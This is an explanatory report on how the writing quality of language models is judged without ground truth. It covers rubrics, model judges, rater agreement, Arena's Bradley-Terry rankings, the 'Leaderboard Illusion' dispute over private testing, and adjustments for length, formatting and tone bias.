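# Judging writing quality and taste in language models without ground truth

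## What makes good writing hard to score?

People ask language models for stories, speeches, essays and letters as well as facts, and developers and buyers want to know which model writes best. But nobody can look up the right answer to an open-ended request, such as one for creative writing, advice or explanation. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of real use involves such requests.

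A short story is hard to score because it has no ground truth, meaning an answer fixed independently of the judge, against which anyone can check a verdict. If one reader prefers a comic story about a lighthouse keeper and another prefers a sad one, no further fact shows which reader erred. In arithmetic, by contrast, 17 × 24 is 408, and a marker who accepts 418 is wrong no matter how many people agree. Programmers can likewise check software by running tests. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, trace the difficulty to the observer, whose knowledge, skills and preferences all shape a judgment of creativity.

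Some requirements for a piece of writing can be checked. Surge AI, which runs its own writing leaderboard and so has a product to promote, gives the example of a prompt for an eight-line poem about the moon. A grader might check that the text is a poem, has eight lines and is about the moon. The sentence "The moon is bright tonight" repeated eight times arguably meets all three requirements, as does a poem that a reader remembers for years. These checks identify responses that ignore the request, but they measure almost none of what makes a reader want to reread a poem.

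Even in a subject with firm right answers, correctness does not fully determine which answer people prefer. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) gathered 2.8 million texts with the votes, prizes and acceptances people had given them. On a mathematics question-and-answer site, automatic correctness checks barely beat chance at predicting which answer had been accepted. Criteria about the writing, such as whether the argument was brief, clear and without skipped steps, predicted it somewhat better.

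### What a score might mean

A high score for a piece of writing can mean that most readers prefer it, that trained readers judge it to be good, or that it has the effect its writer intended. People easily confuse these meanings because a good text often does well on all three, but a text can do well on one and poorly on another.

Popular preference and trained judgment often differ about novels. *Measuring Literary Quality* (Feldkamp, Bizzoni and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 indicators of quality across more than 9,000 novels, including university syllabuses, anthologies, prizes, library holdings and reader ratings on the website Goodreads. Works that experts favoured tended to score lower on Goodreads. James Joyce's *Ulysses* averaged 3.75 stars there, while *The Hunger Games* and the first Harry Potter book each averaged above 4.3. However, novels longlisted for awards tended to score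 higher on Goodreads. Experience may explain part of the gap, since someone who has read hundreds of ghost stories recognises a stock ending that a newcomer finds clever. Purpose may also matter, because a person reading for pleasure wants different things from a book than a person choosing texts to teach.

Whether a text has its intended effect is a separate question from whether readers like it or experts judge it good. A reader may find a fundraising letter too sentimental and still donate, or admire it and give nothing. Somebody can count the donations without asking anyone's opinion of the prose, but a text can also succeed by misleading its readers. An expert's opinion that a text would work still counts as trained judgment until somebody observes the effect.

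Readers also vary a great deal in how they rate books. In *Are some books better than others?*, Rosenbusch and Korthals (2025) analysed 566,121 Goodreads ratings and found that the book accounted for about 3.5% of the variation and the person rating it for about 30%. Among experienced reviewers, the book's share rose to 7.7% and the rater's fell to 18%. They conclude that a stranger's rating is almost no help in predicting whether another reader will enjoy the book.

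That conclusion needs some care because the 30% measures how generous each person is on average, and a harsh rater and a kind one may still rank the same books in the same order. The sample also excludes the worst writing, since professionally published books have passed an editor and been chosen by their readers. Texts from a strong and a weak language model may differ more than two published novels do. The figures still show that a handful of raw star ratings is a poor basis for calling one text better than another.

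### Ways of collecting a verdict

Pairwise comparison removes the problem of harsh and generous raters. A reader sees two texts written to the same prompt and says which is better. A harsh reader marks both down, which doesn't change the choice. People also seem to be more consistent at comparing than at giving marks. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings both ways, and their comparisons agreed better than their scores in 14 of 15 groupings by type of painting and quality judged. But a comparison doesn't show how good either text is, so the winner of a pair may still be a bad story. Comparison also takes many judgments, since ten stories make 45 pairs, and turning the results into a single ranking requires a statistical formula.

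A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring a text. Motwani and colleagues score short fiction on 13 criteria, including adherence to the prompt, plot coherence, pacing, dialogue, narrative voice and originality. Such a list shows the reasons for a verdict and can show that a story has good dialogue and a weak ending, but it does not supply ground truth. One criterion is "Does the story evoke a genuine emotional response?", which only a reader's reaction can settle. Somebody must also decide how much each criterion counts, and a different weighting could change the winner. A writing benchmark by Lech Mazur, which Motwani and colleagues also use, gives 60% of the weight to eight questions about craft and 40% to ten questions about whether the story integrates required elements, such as a given object or setting. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic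 Story Generation and Understanding*, recommend measuring individual attributes of a narrative instead of seeking one general benchmark of narrative quality.

How much of readers' taste a list of criteria can capture seems to depend on whose taste it is. Spangher and colleagues tested this on stories from a Reddit writing forum. They trained one model on scores for up to 144 criteria and another on those scores plus the full text. Given one upvoted story and one that was not, the first model picked the upvoted story 66.5% of the time and the second 79.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The criteria therefore accounted for (66.5 − 50) / (79.2 − 50), or about 57%, of the full model's improvement over guessing. Part of the remainder came from cues unrelated to quality, and removing those lowered the full model's figure towards 73%, which still left a gap. For expert "best of" lists of stories,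 the researchers found no gap.

Human readers are slow and expensive, so many evaluations instead use a model judge, a language model prompted to score or compare texts. For one test, Motwani and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a prompt, two stories and eight considerations, including originality, coherence and the avoidance of clichés, and had it rank the stories. They had it judge each of 40 pairs seven times and randomly swapped the order of the stories. Repetition averages out the judge's inconsistency between runs, but it doesn't remove a bias the judge shows every time.

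A reward model also replaces the human reader, but developers have to train it, whereas a model judge needs only instructions. They collect pairs of texts in which people have chosen one over the other, and adjust the model until it tends to give the chosen text the higher score. It can then score texts that no person has read. No one has to define good writing, because the reward model learns whatever patterns separate the chosen texts from the rejected ones, but these can include patterns that have little to do with quality.

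Developers also use preferences to train the writing model itself. The model produces several answers to a prompt, a reward model or a model judge scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Other methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the writing model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected texts.

### How far readers agree

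With no answer key, researchers usually check a verdict against other verdicts. Inter-rater agreement is how often, or how far beyond chance, separate judges reach the same one. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two people agree, but some of that agreement comes from luck: two people who toss coins over pairs of stories will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the agreement observed and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

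κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to three or more judges.

An evaluation by Motwani and colleagues shows how much correcting for chance can lower measured agreement. Three people compared 500 pairs of stories, one written by a model before special training and one by the same model afterward, without knowing which was which. Any two judges agreed on 76.8% to 84.8% of the pairs. But the trained model won 70.5% of the comparisons, and two people who picked its story that often without reading either one would agree about 58% of the time (0.705² + 0.295²). With a typical observed agreement of 81%, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.81 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.55. The researchers report 0.548, which by convention counts as moderate agreement.

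When judges give marks or rankings, rank correlation is often more useful. Suppose one reader gives three stories 2, 3 and 4 out of 5, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. The readers never give a story the same mark, but they put the stories in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. A value of 0 means the two orders have no consistent relation, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. When there are no ties, Kendall's version takes the number of pairs of stories that both readers put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Spearman's version correlates the stories' positions in the two rankings.

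Agreement among raters varies widely with the task. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists results from pass/fail tests of story craft, adapted from a standard test of creativity. Experts reached kappas of only 0.27 to 0.39 on matters such as plot, pacing and character. In *ICLE++* (2026), annotators scoring the overall quality of essays reached 0.755 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that can give partial credit for near misses. The two statistics are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large. Training and detailed instructions can raise agreement, and the essay annotators suggested adding more examples and a description of each half-point score.

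Judges can agree closely on a score that doesn't measure quality. If they were told to prefer whichever story has more words, for example, they would agree almost perfectly. Judges may also disagree for reasons other than carelessness. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) cites an argument by Amidei and colleagues that low agreement may reflect real variation in how people interpret language.

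### The agreement ceiling

Disagreement among readers limits how well any judge can appear to do. Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that for every pair of stories there is a majority taste, the choice that most readers would make, and that each reader independently matches it 80% of the time. Two readers agree when both match the majority or when both depart from it:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68

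If each reader disagrees with the majority on one pair of texts in five, independently of other readers, then two readers agree with each other on 68% of pairs. A judge that always predicts the majority's preference would match any one reader only 80% of the time.

A judge can agree with readers more often than they agree with one another and still fall far short of 100%. If each reader independently has an 80% chance of picking the text most readers prefer, a judge that always picks that text will agree with a single reader only 80% of the time. That ceiling rises to 89.6% when the judge is compared with the majority vote of three readers, because their vote picks the preferred text that often (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2).

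Researchers often treat the rate at which two people agree as the limit on how often a model can agree with them. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts compared pairs of research reports and agreed 71.4% of the time, which the paper treats as a practical upper bound for a model trained on their choices. Under the assumptions of the invented example, experts who agree that often each match the majority about 83% of the time, and a model could match a single expert at most that often. The paper's system reached 65.68%, so it may have had more room to improve than the 71.4% bound suggests.

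*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) used a simulation to show that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two artificial annotators labelled items with some randomness and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16. A model trained on their labels agreed with them at 0.35, because it always gave the likelier label. The advantage disappeared when the annotators relied heavily on information the model lacked, which is a real possibility with fiction.

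This also happens outside simulations. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts and model judges decided whether answers to scientific questions contained particular claims. One model judge agreed with an expert at an average kappa of 0.59, compared with 0.48 between two experts. The paper describes this as alignment with a noisy panel and declines to call the judge superior to the experts.

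Agreement figures alone cannot distinguish readers with fixed tastes from inconsistent ones. Suppose four readers in five always prefer plain prose and the fifth always prefers ornate prose. Two readers picked at random agree 68% of the time, and a perfect predictor of majority taste matches the average reader 80% of the time. Both figures would be the same if every reader independently chose the plain version 80% of the time. But with fixed tastes, the predictor is always right for readers who prefer plain prose and always wrong for the rest. Asking people to judge the same pairs twice would help, since readers with fixed tastes would repeat their choices and inconsistent ones often would not.

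Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, argue that professional disagreement about creative work often reflects real differences in taste. The 28 professionals who judged AI-generated images, videos and page designs for the study agreed more on whether a design followed its prompt than on whether it was visually appealing. The study did not cover prose, but if readers of stories divide in the same way, improving a judge's predictions of the majority's preferences will make it less accurate for other readers.

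## How do readers' votes become a ranking of models?

The best-known ranking of language models by readers' votes comes from Arena, a preference arena, which is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. It began in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. According to Arena's *FAQ*, it now funds itself by selling evaluations to businesses and AI developers, so some of the companies it ranks are potential customers.

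A visitor to Arena types a prompt, such as a request for a ghost story set on a night train. The site sends the prompt to two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie, and the site reveals which models wrote them only after the vote. Arena ignores any vote cast after the names appear, since a fan of one company might vote for its product.

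Arena also discards some anonymous votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists a filter for prompts that try to expose a model's identity, such as "What is your name?", which removes under 4% of votes. Another filter limits repeats of very common prompts and removes about 10%. Since September 2025, Arena has also dropped votes from people whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal. None of these filters would detect a reader who recognises a model by its prose.

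### From votes to ratings

The simplest ranking would list each model's share of wins, but a model that faced only weak opponents would then look too good. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns many pairwise results into one strength rating per competitor. If model A has rating *a* and model B has rating *b*, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

The constant 400 puts the ratings on the Elo scale used in chess. If A is 100 points ahead, (b − a)/400 is −0.25, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.562, and 1/1.562 is about 0.64. Readers should therefore prefer A's answer about 64% of the time. A 400-point lead corresponds to 91%.

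Arena calculates the set of ratings that would have made the actual votes most probable. If there were only two models and A won 640 of 1,000 votes, the best fit would put A 100 points ahead. With hundreds of models, Arena fits all the ratings together, so a win over a strong opponent raises a model's rating more than a win over a weak one. The next calculation includes the night-train vote along with all the earlier votes. For a model with 20,000 votes, changing one loss to a win adds roughly 0.03 points.

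The formula also predicts results for pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A is 200 points ahead of C and should beat it about 76% of the time. That prediction assumes that one score per model is enough to predict readers' preferences, which may not be true of taste. Suppose three readers rank three stories, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three readers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three stories the same rating, although every pair has a clear winner.

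Uneven numbers of votes can also make a ranking less accurate. Arena first used Elo ratings, which change after each contest, and switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) fitted several rating systems to part of two collections of votes and checked the rankings against win rates in the rest. Glicko, a system from competitive video gaming, gave the most consistent results. Bradley–Terry could be accurate, but only when each model had about the same number of comparisons. In July 2025, Arena improved its weighting scheme to give less weight to comparisons between models that appear often.

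### Ties, margins of error and the pool

The basic formula doesn't account for ties. One remedy is to count a tie as half a win for each side, but this pulls ratings together because even a much stronger model ties sometimes. In mid-November 2026, a Google model led Arena's overall table with a rating of 1,526, and an early version of GPT-4 had 1,288. Those ratings imply that the Google model would beat the older one about 80% of the time. Arena also publishes the table without tied votes, where the ratings were 1,550 and 1,202, which imply a win rate of about 88%. Ties made up about 23% of the Google model's votes.

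Every rating also has a confidence interval, a range that allows for luck in which votes came in. Under the formula, one percentage point of win rate between evenly matched models corresponds to about 7 rating points. The usual 95% margin of error on a 50% win rate from *n* votes is 98/√*n* percentage points, so the margin on the rating is about 680/√*n* points. For the leader, with 4,273 votes, that is about ±10 points, which matches the figure in Arena's table. Halving the margin requires four times as many votes.

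Because the intervals overlap, Arena gives each model a range of possible ranks as well as a single rank. The leader's rating could have been as low as 1,516. Two other models, rated 1,522 ± 5 and 1,511 ± 6, could have been above that, so the leader's range ran from first to third. The intervals account for chance but not for any unusual tastes among Arena's visitors, and more votes from the same people would not correct for those tastes.

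A rating is meaningful only relative to the ratings of other models in the pool, because adding 100 points to every rating would not change any predicted win rate. A model could gain 50 points on its rivals because it improved or because Arena's visitors began asking for things it does well.

### The creative-writing ranking

Arena calculates a separate ranking from votes on creative prompts. *Chatbot Arena Categories*, by Li, Chiang and colleagues, describes how a language model identifies these prompts using a checklist. The checklist covers originality and imagination, emotional or artistic expression, requests for a unique perspective, and writing that goes beyond factual reporting. A request for a humorously sarcastic thank-you email qualifies, but a request for an ordinary one doesn't. The category extends beyond fiction to jokes, explanations of memes, and prompts such as "Describe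 the colour yellow as if it were a texture" and "what is the true motive of life?"

The sorting is imperfect. When Li and colleagues launched the category, their classifier matched reference labels on 96.1% of prompts. The figures imply that only about 7.5% of the prompts were creative, so a classifier that rejected every prompt would have scored about 92%. Their classifier found 96.6% of the creative prompts, but according to the reference labels, a third of the prompts it put in the category did not belong there. Those labels came from another language model, so they were not ground truth.

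Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first among 425 models in Arena's creative-writing standings dated November 22, 2026. But it ranked eighth among 427 in the overall standings for the same day, which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led (Arena, 2026).

| Model | Creative writing: rank (rating) | Overall: rank (rating) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1 (1,525) | 8 (1,502) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 (1,521) | 2 (1,520) |
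| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 (1,518) | 5 (1,507) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4 (1,518) | 1 (1,527) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5 (1,504) | 3 (1,512) |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 12 (1,488) | 4 (1,512) |

Claude Fable 5.2 ranks higher in creative writing than it does overall, which shows that it does better against its rivals on creative prompts. Its higher rating for creative writing does not by itself show that it writes stories better than it does other things, because Arena fits the two sets of ratings separately. Some older models have a larger gap between their two ranks. OpenAI's GPT-5 with high reasoning effort was 113th overall and 163rd in creative writing, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 95th overall and 61st in creative writing.

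Some of these differences have lasted. In 2024, Li and colleagues found that, compared with other top models, Gemini 1.5 Pro did exceptionally well on creative writing and OpenAI's o1-mini did poorly. In November 2026, Gemini 1.5 Pro still ranked 49 places higher in creative writing than overall, and o1-mini ranked 25 places lower. But the category rankings were broadly similar in 2024, and they still share many of their top models.

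The differences at the top are tiny. Claude Fable 5.2's 4-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon implies that readers would prefer its answer 50.6% of the time. Even against the model in 15th place, 43 points behind, it would win only about 56% of the time. The creative category had 1.5 million votes, about 16% of all votes, so its margins of error are wider. A model with 4,273 votes overall would have about 700 in creative writing at the usual share, which gives a margin of about ±26 points, while only 7 points separate the top four models.

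### Votes from ordinary chats

People who visit Arena to compare models may vote differently from people who are trying to get something done. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking that draws votes from ordinary use of a chat product. During a conversation, the software occasionally offers a comparison, which the user can decline before seeing any answers. Users who accept see two unnamed answers, one from the model they were already using and one from a different model. They can choose either one or mark both as good or both as bad. The conversation then continues from the winning answer, so the user has some reason to choose carefully.

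This method lets people vote in a more natural setting, but the voters are still not typical of the public. Among the users Scale AI described, 88.6% had a college degree and the median age was 31. Users who made fewer than 20 comparisons supplied 95.3% of the total, so no small group dominated the results. Most prompts were conversational, including questions, chitchat and requests for text, and 12.4% were about coding.

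Scale AI also uses the Bradley–Terry model. It counts a tie as half a win and, like Arena, adjusts for length and formatting, which is called style control. It sets the rating of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to 1,000 and rates other models relative to it. Llama 4 Maverick had about 1,327 points in Arena's overall table, so ratings from the two sites can't be compared directly.

The order of the models can also differ between sites. When Showdown launched in September 2025, GPT-5 Chat was first with 1,113 points and Claude Opus 4.1 was second with 1,094. In Arena's overall ranking of November 2026, Claude Opus 4.1 was 34 places above GPT-5 Chat. The sites differ in their users, prompts and statistical adjustments, and the rankings are more than a year apart, so these figures don't show which difference matters most.

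Arena has since added a similar source of votes. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chat sessions into comparisons, and in May it began counting those votes. Arena found two new biases in them. Users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now estimates both effects and adjusts the ratings for them.

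### The "Leaderboard Illusion" dispute

A ranking can also mislead if some competitors get more attempts than others. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) alleged that Arena gave a few large companies such advantages. They analysed records of about 2 million comparisons and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which develops models that Arena ranks, and they started the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

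Singh and colleagues objected mainly to private testing, which let developers enter unreleased models under code names, see the scores and release only the model they liked best. They counted 27 private variants from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. They found none from academic labs and concluded that only certain developers knew they could test several variants.

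Arena replied that every developer could test as many variants as Arena's system had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. It also denied having a secret policy. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, had published testing rules on March 1, 2024, and LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* let developers test unreleased models anonymously, so private testing was public knowledge. But Arena also promised that a future policy would explicitly allow multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear.

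#### Why the best of several scores is too high

Choosing the best of several scores tends to overstate a model's true rating, because some scores are high by luck. Suppose a developer enters two identical models whose true rating is 1,200, and each score is equally likely to be 1,190 or 1,210, independently of the other. At least one model scores 1,210 in three cases out of four, so the better score averages 1,205, and the developer gains 5 points on average without improving either model. Singh and colleagues point out that this selection breaks the Bradley–Terry model's assumption that each rating is an unbiased estimate.

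The gain grows with the number of attempts and with the noise in each score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 identical models will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations too high, the best of 27 about 2.0, and the best of 50 about 2.25. The rough margin-of-error calculation above gives a standard deviation of about 6 points after 3,000 votes, so the best of 50 would score about 14 points too high. Arena calculated a similar figure of about 11 points.

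An 11-point gain changes a model's expected win rate by less than two percentage points, but it can move the model up several places. In the overall standings of November 2026, it would have moved the tenth model, which had 1,501 points, into a tie with the third and fourth.

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on Arena. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly objected that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores did not really differ, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from this noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

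The paper's simulations suggested larger gains, but the figures in its text conflict, with about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 from 20. Arena replied that the simulated gains depend on how much the variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena also argued that finding a developer's best model is a useful service. If one variant really pleases voters more, its higher score is not a statistical error. But a developer with 27 attempts is more likely to find such a variant than a developer with one, and the winner may suit Arena's visitors better than it suits other readers.

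#### Who gets the data

The other main criticism was that Arena gave some developers more prompts and votes than others, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the maximum for the small developer Reka was 3.3%. Arena agreed that it showed the best models more often and said this gave visitors a better experience.

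Arena also objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models, putting it at 40.9%. Most of that disagreement is about definitions. The paper counts fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from open-weight ones, and the two groups together come to 38.6%.

Singh and colleagues tested whether Arena data helps by training versions of a model on mixtures with different amounts of it. Raising the share from none to 70% increased the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as the judge, so the result does not show a gain among human voters. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its rankings closely match Arena's. But even if the rankings match for ordinary models, a model trained for one test may not gain as much on the other, so the size of the advantage on Arena remains unknown.

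The researchers also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it had officially listed only 47 as retired. Once Arena stops comparing a model with new ones, the model's rating still reflects earlier prompts and opponents and may no longer be accurate.

### What Arena has changed

Arena has accepted some of the criticism. It keeps a public list of retired models and openly allows every developer to test multiple variants under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy in force since April 30, 2026. A developer that announces a model on Arena before its public release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* makes the ranking code public, so anyone can check the calculations.

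On September 18, 2025, Arena made the change that deals most directly with lucky scores. If a developer tested a model privately before release, Arena now marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A lucky score tends to fall as those votes come in. If old and new votes count equally, a score inflated by 11 points after 3,000 private votes will be inflated by only about 5.5 points after 3,000 new ones.

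The two strictest proposals from Singh and colleagues were that Arena publish every private score and limit each developer to a few variants at a time, such as three. Arena still reports private results only to the developer and sets no fixed limit on variants. It also shares conversations from private tests to help developers improve their models. New votes can correct for luck, but they won't remove the advantage of a model that its developer chose or trained to please Arena's voters, because the new votes come from the same kind of people.

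## How much do length, formatting and tone sway the verdict?

A reader may prefer one of two answers for what it says, or because it is longer, has tidy headings or sounds friendly. The basic Bradley–Terry model doesn't distinguish these reasons and attributes every win to the language model's strength. If readers tend to prefer longer text for its length, which is called length bias, a developer can raise a model's rating by training it to write more. Arena uses style control, a statistical adjustment that estimates ratings with length and formatting held equal.

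### How style control works

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* set out the method in 2024. The calculation still gives each model a strength, but it also includes four features of the answers: their length and their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For models A and B,

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing, so it is 0 for an even contest. Each *z* measures how much more of one feature A's answer has than B's, and each γ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. Fitting the equation to the votes estimates the γs and the strengths together.

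LMSYS first computes the length feature as a relative difference, (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B). A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. LMSYS then rescales each feature so that the γs are comparable.

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, so its log-odds of winning are ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Suppose also that A usually writes longer answers, and that the extra length adds 0.25 to the log-odds. Subtracting that leaves 0.155, which corresponds to a win rate of about 54%. On Arena's scale, A's lead shrinks from about 70 points to about 27.

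The 0.25 has to be estimated from the votes. Model A's answers vary in length, so the calculation can compare how A does when its answer is much longer than its opponent's with how it does otherwise. If A and hundreds of other models do better with longer answers, the calculation attributes part of A's success to length. If A's answers were always exactly twice as long as everyone else's, the votes in A's contests couldn't separate its strength from its length, and the estimate would depend entirely on other models.

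In the 2024 votes, length had a coefficient (γ) of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaled units are standard deviations, an answer with a length advantage of one unit would beat an equally strong model's answer about 56% of the time. An answer with a one-unit advantage on each of the three kinds of formatting would win only about 52% of the time. These coefficients depend on which other features are in the calculation. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient rose to 0.111 for lists and 0.056 for bold text, presumably because longer answers also tend to have more formatting.

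### What moved in the rankings

Style control changed several well-known models' ranks in 2024:

| Model | All prompts: before → after | Hard prompts: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |

GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini had tied with much better-regarded models, which puzzled people, but both fell below most of them. LMSYS also said Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank did not change, and it gained only one place on hard prompts.

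In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to tone and emoji. A Google model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and the calculation also included the number of emoji. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, both known for their emotional style, fell in the ranking, and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. Emoji had almost no effect once the other features were included (a coefficient of −0.004). The coefficients were 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.043 for a negative one, both much smaller in size than the 0.238 for length.

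The raw win rates suggest a larger effect of tone, with very positive answers beating neutral ones 64% of the time. But those answers may also have been longer or come from stronger models, and the raw rates don't adjust for either. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some were harsh but correct. LMArena's example of a very negative answer bluntly tells a user that nobody has ever transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. A tone label can therefore partly reflect how good an answer is.

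The effect of style also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected its search rankings differently from ordinary chat, and it went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model for search. Scale AI also adjusts for loading time, since a reader may favour the answer that arrives first.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), the largest recent test, analysed about 137,000 French votes from Compar:IA, a preference arena run by the French government, and added measures of vocabulary and sentence structure. When all features were analysed together, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, and one standard deviation more length with 8%. Variety of vocabulary had a stronger association, at 17%. Even that is small for a single vote, since 17% higher odds turn an even contest into a 54% win rate.

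Small effects can still move a model many places in the ranking, because a model tends to keep the same habits in every answer and many models have similar ratings. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, turning on the site's own style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first.

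Extra length mattered much more when answers were short. One standard deviation more length went with 45% higher odds of winning among short answers, but only 6% among long ones. Readers may want a fuller answer only up to a point. Bold text went with 16% higher odds after a single turn and 3% in conversations of several turns, while the figure for vocabulary barely changed. People choose whether to continue a conversation, so this doesn't prove that readers start to ignore a model's formatting as they spend more time with it.

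When users asked a model to write something, bold text was associated with 15% higher odds of winning the vote, and emoji with 12% higher odds. These figures come from 12,587 votes that were sorted by task using a list of French keywords. Zilinskas and colleagues did not check the sorting and treat the results as exploratory.

#### Readers of stories

People who rate chat answers reward length. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was more strongly linked to ratings than any other feature examined. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher, compared with 1.9 points for lists and headings. The comparison held the prompt and the model constant, so the link can't be explained simply by better models writing more.

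The evidence on stories is less consistent. Before *LitBench* (2025) balanced its pairs of Reddit stories, the more popular story was the longer one 65% of the time. But Motwani and colleagues found no significant difference in how often their three readers chose the trained model's stories when these were longer or shorter (z = −1.01; significance requires a value beyond ±1.96). Reddit readers chose what to read and vote on, whereas Motwani and colleagues assigned the pairs. The two sets of stories also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference explains the results.

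### AlpacaEval at equal length

Model judges can have a length bias too, and developers can easily exploit it because they can run the test as often as they like. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) studied a version of AlpacaEval, an automatic test with 805 instructions. In that version, GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. A model's score was its average chance of winning.

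Dubois and colleagues showed that the score was easy to manipulate. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when they told it to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible.

Their correction asks what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It first fits a formula to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds of winning = model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term

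The model term measures the general gap between the two models. The instruction term accounts for the baseline doing better on some instructions than on others. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in the length difference counts for less: one standard deviation gives 0.76, two give 0.96 and three give 0.995. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero, recalculate the chance of winning on each instruction and average the results.

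After correcting for length, the win rate was 41.9% for the concise version and 51.6% for the detailed one. The remaining gap may not be an error, since a concise answer may leave out something useful. The correction also helped models that naturally wrote less. For example, Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%.

The length-corrected ranking was closer to Arena's, with a rank correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94 across 38 models. Arena did not yet adjust for length, so its ranking still reflected readers' taste for long answers. The improvement suggests that the model judge overvalued length relative to those readers, but it doesn't show that the corrected score measures quality independently of length. With so few models, the gain could also be due to chance (p = 0.07).

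Correcting for length creates new ways to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The formula then treated the losses as an effect of length, which raised the score from 3.7% uncorrected to 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length term reduced that to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected score.

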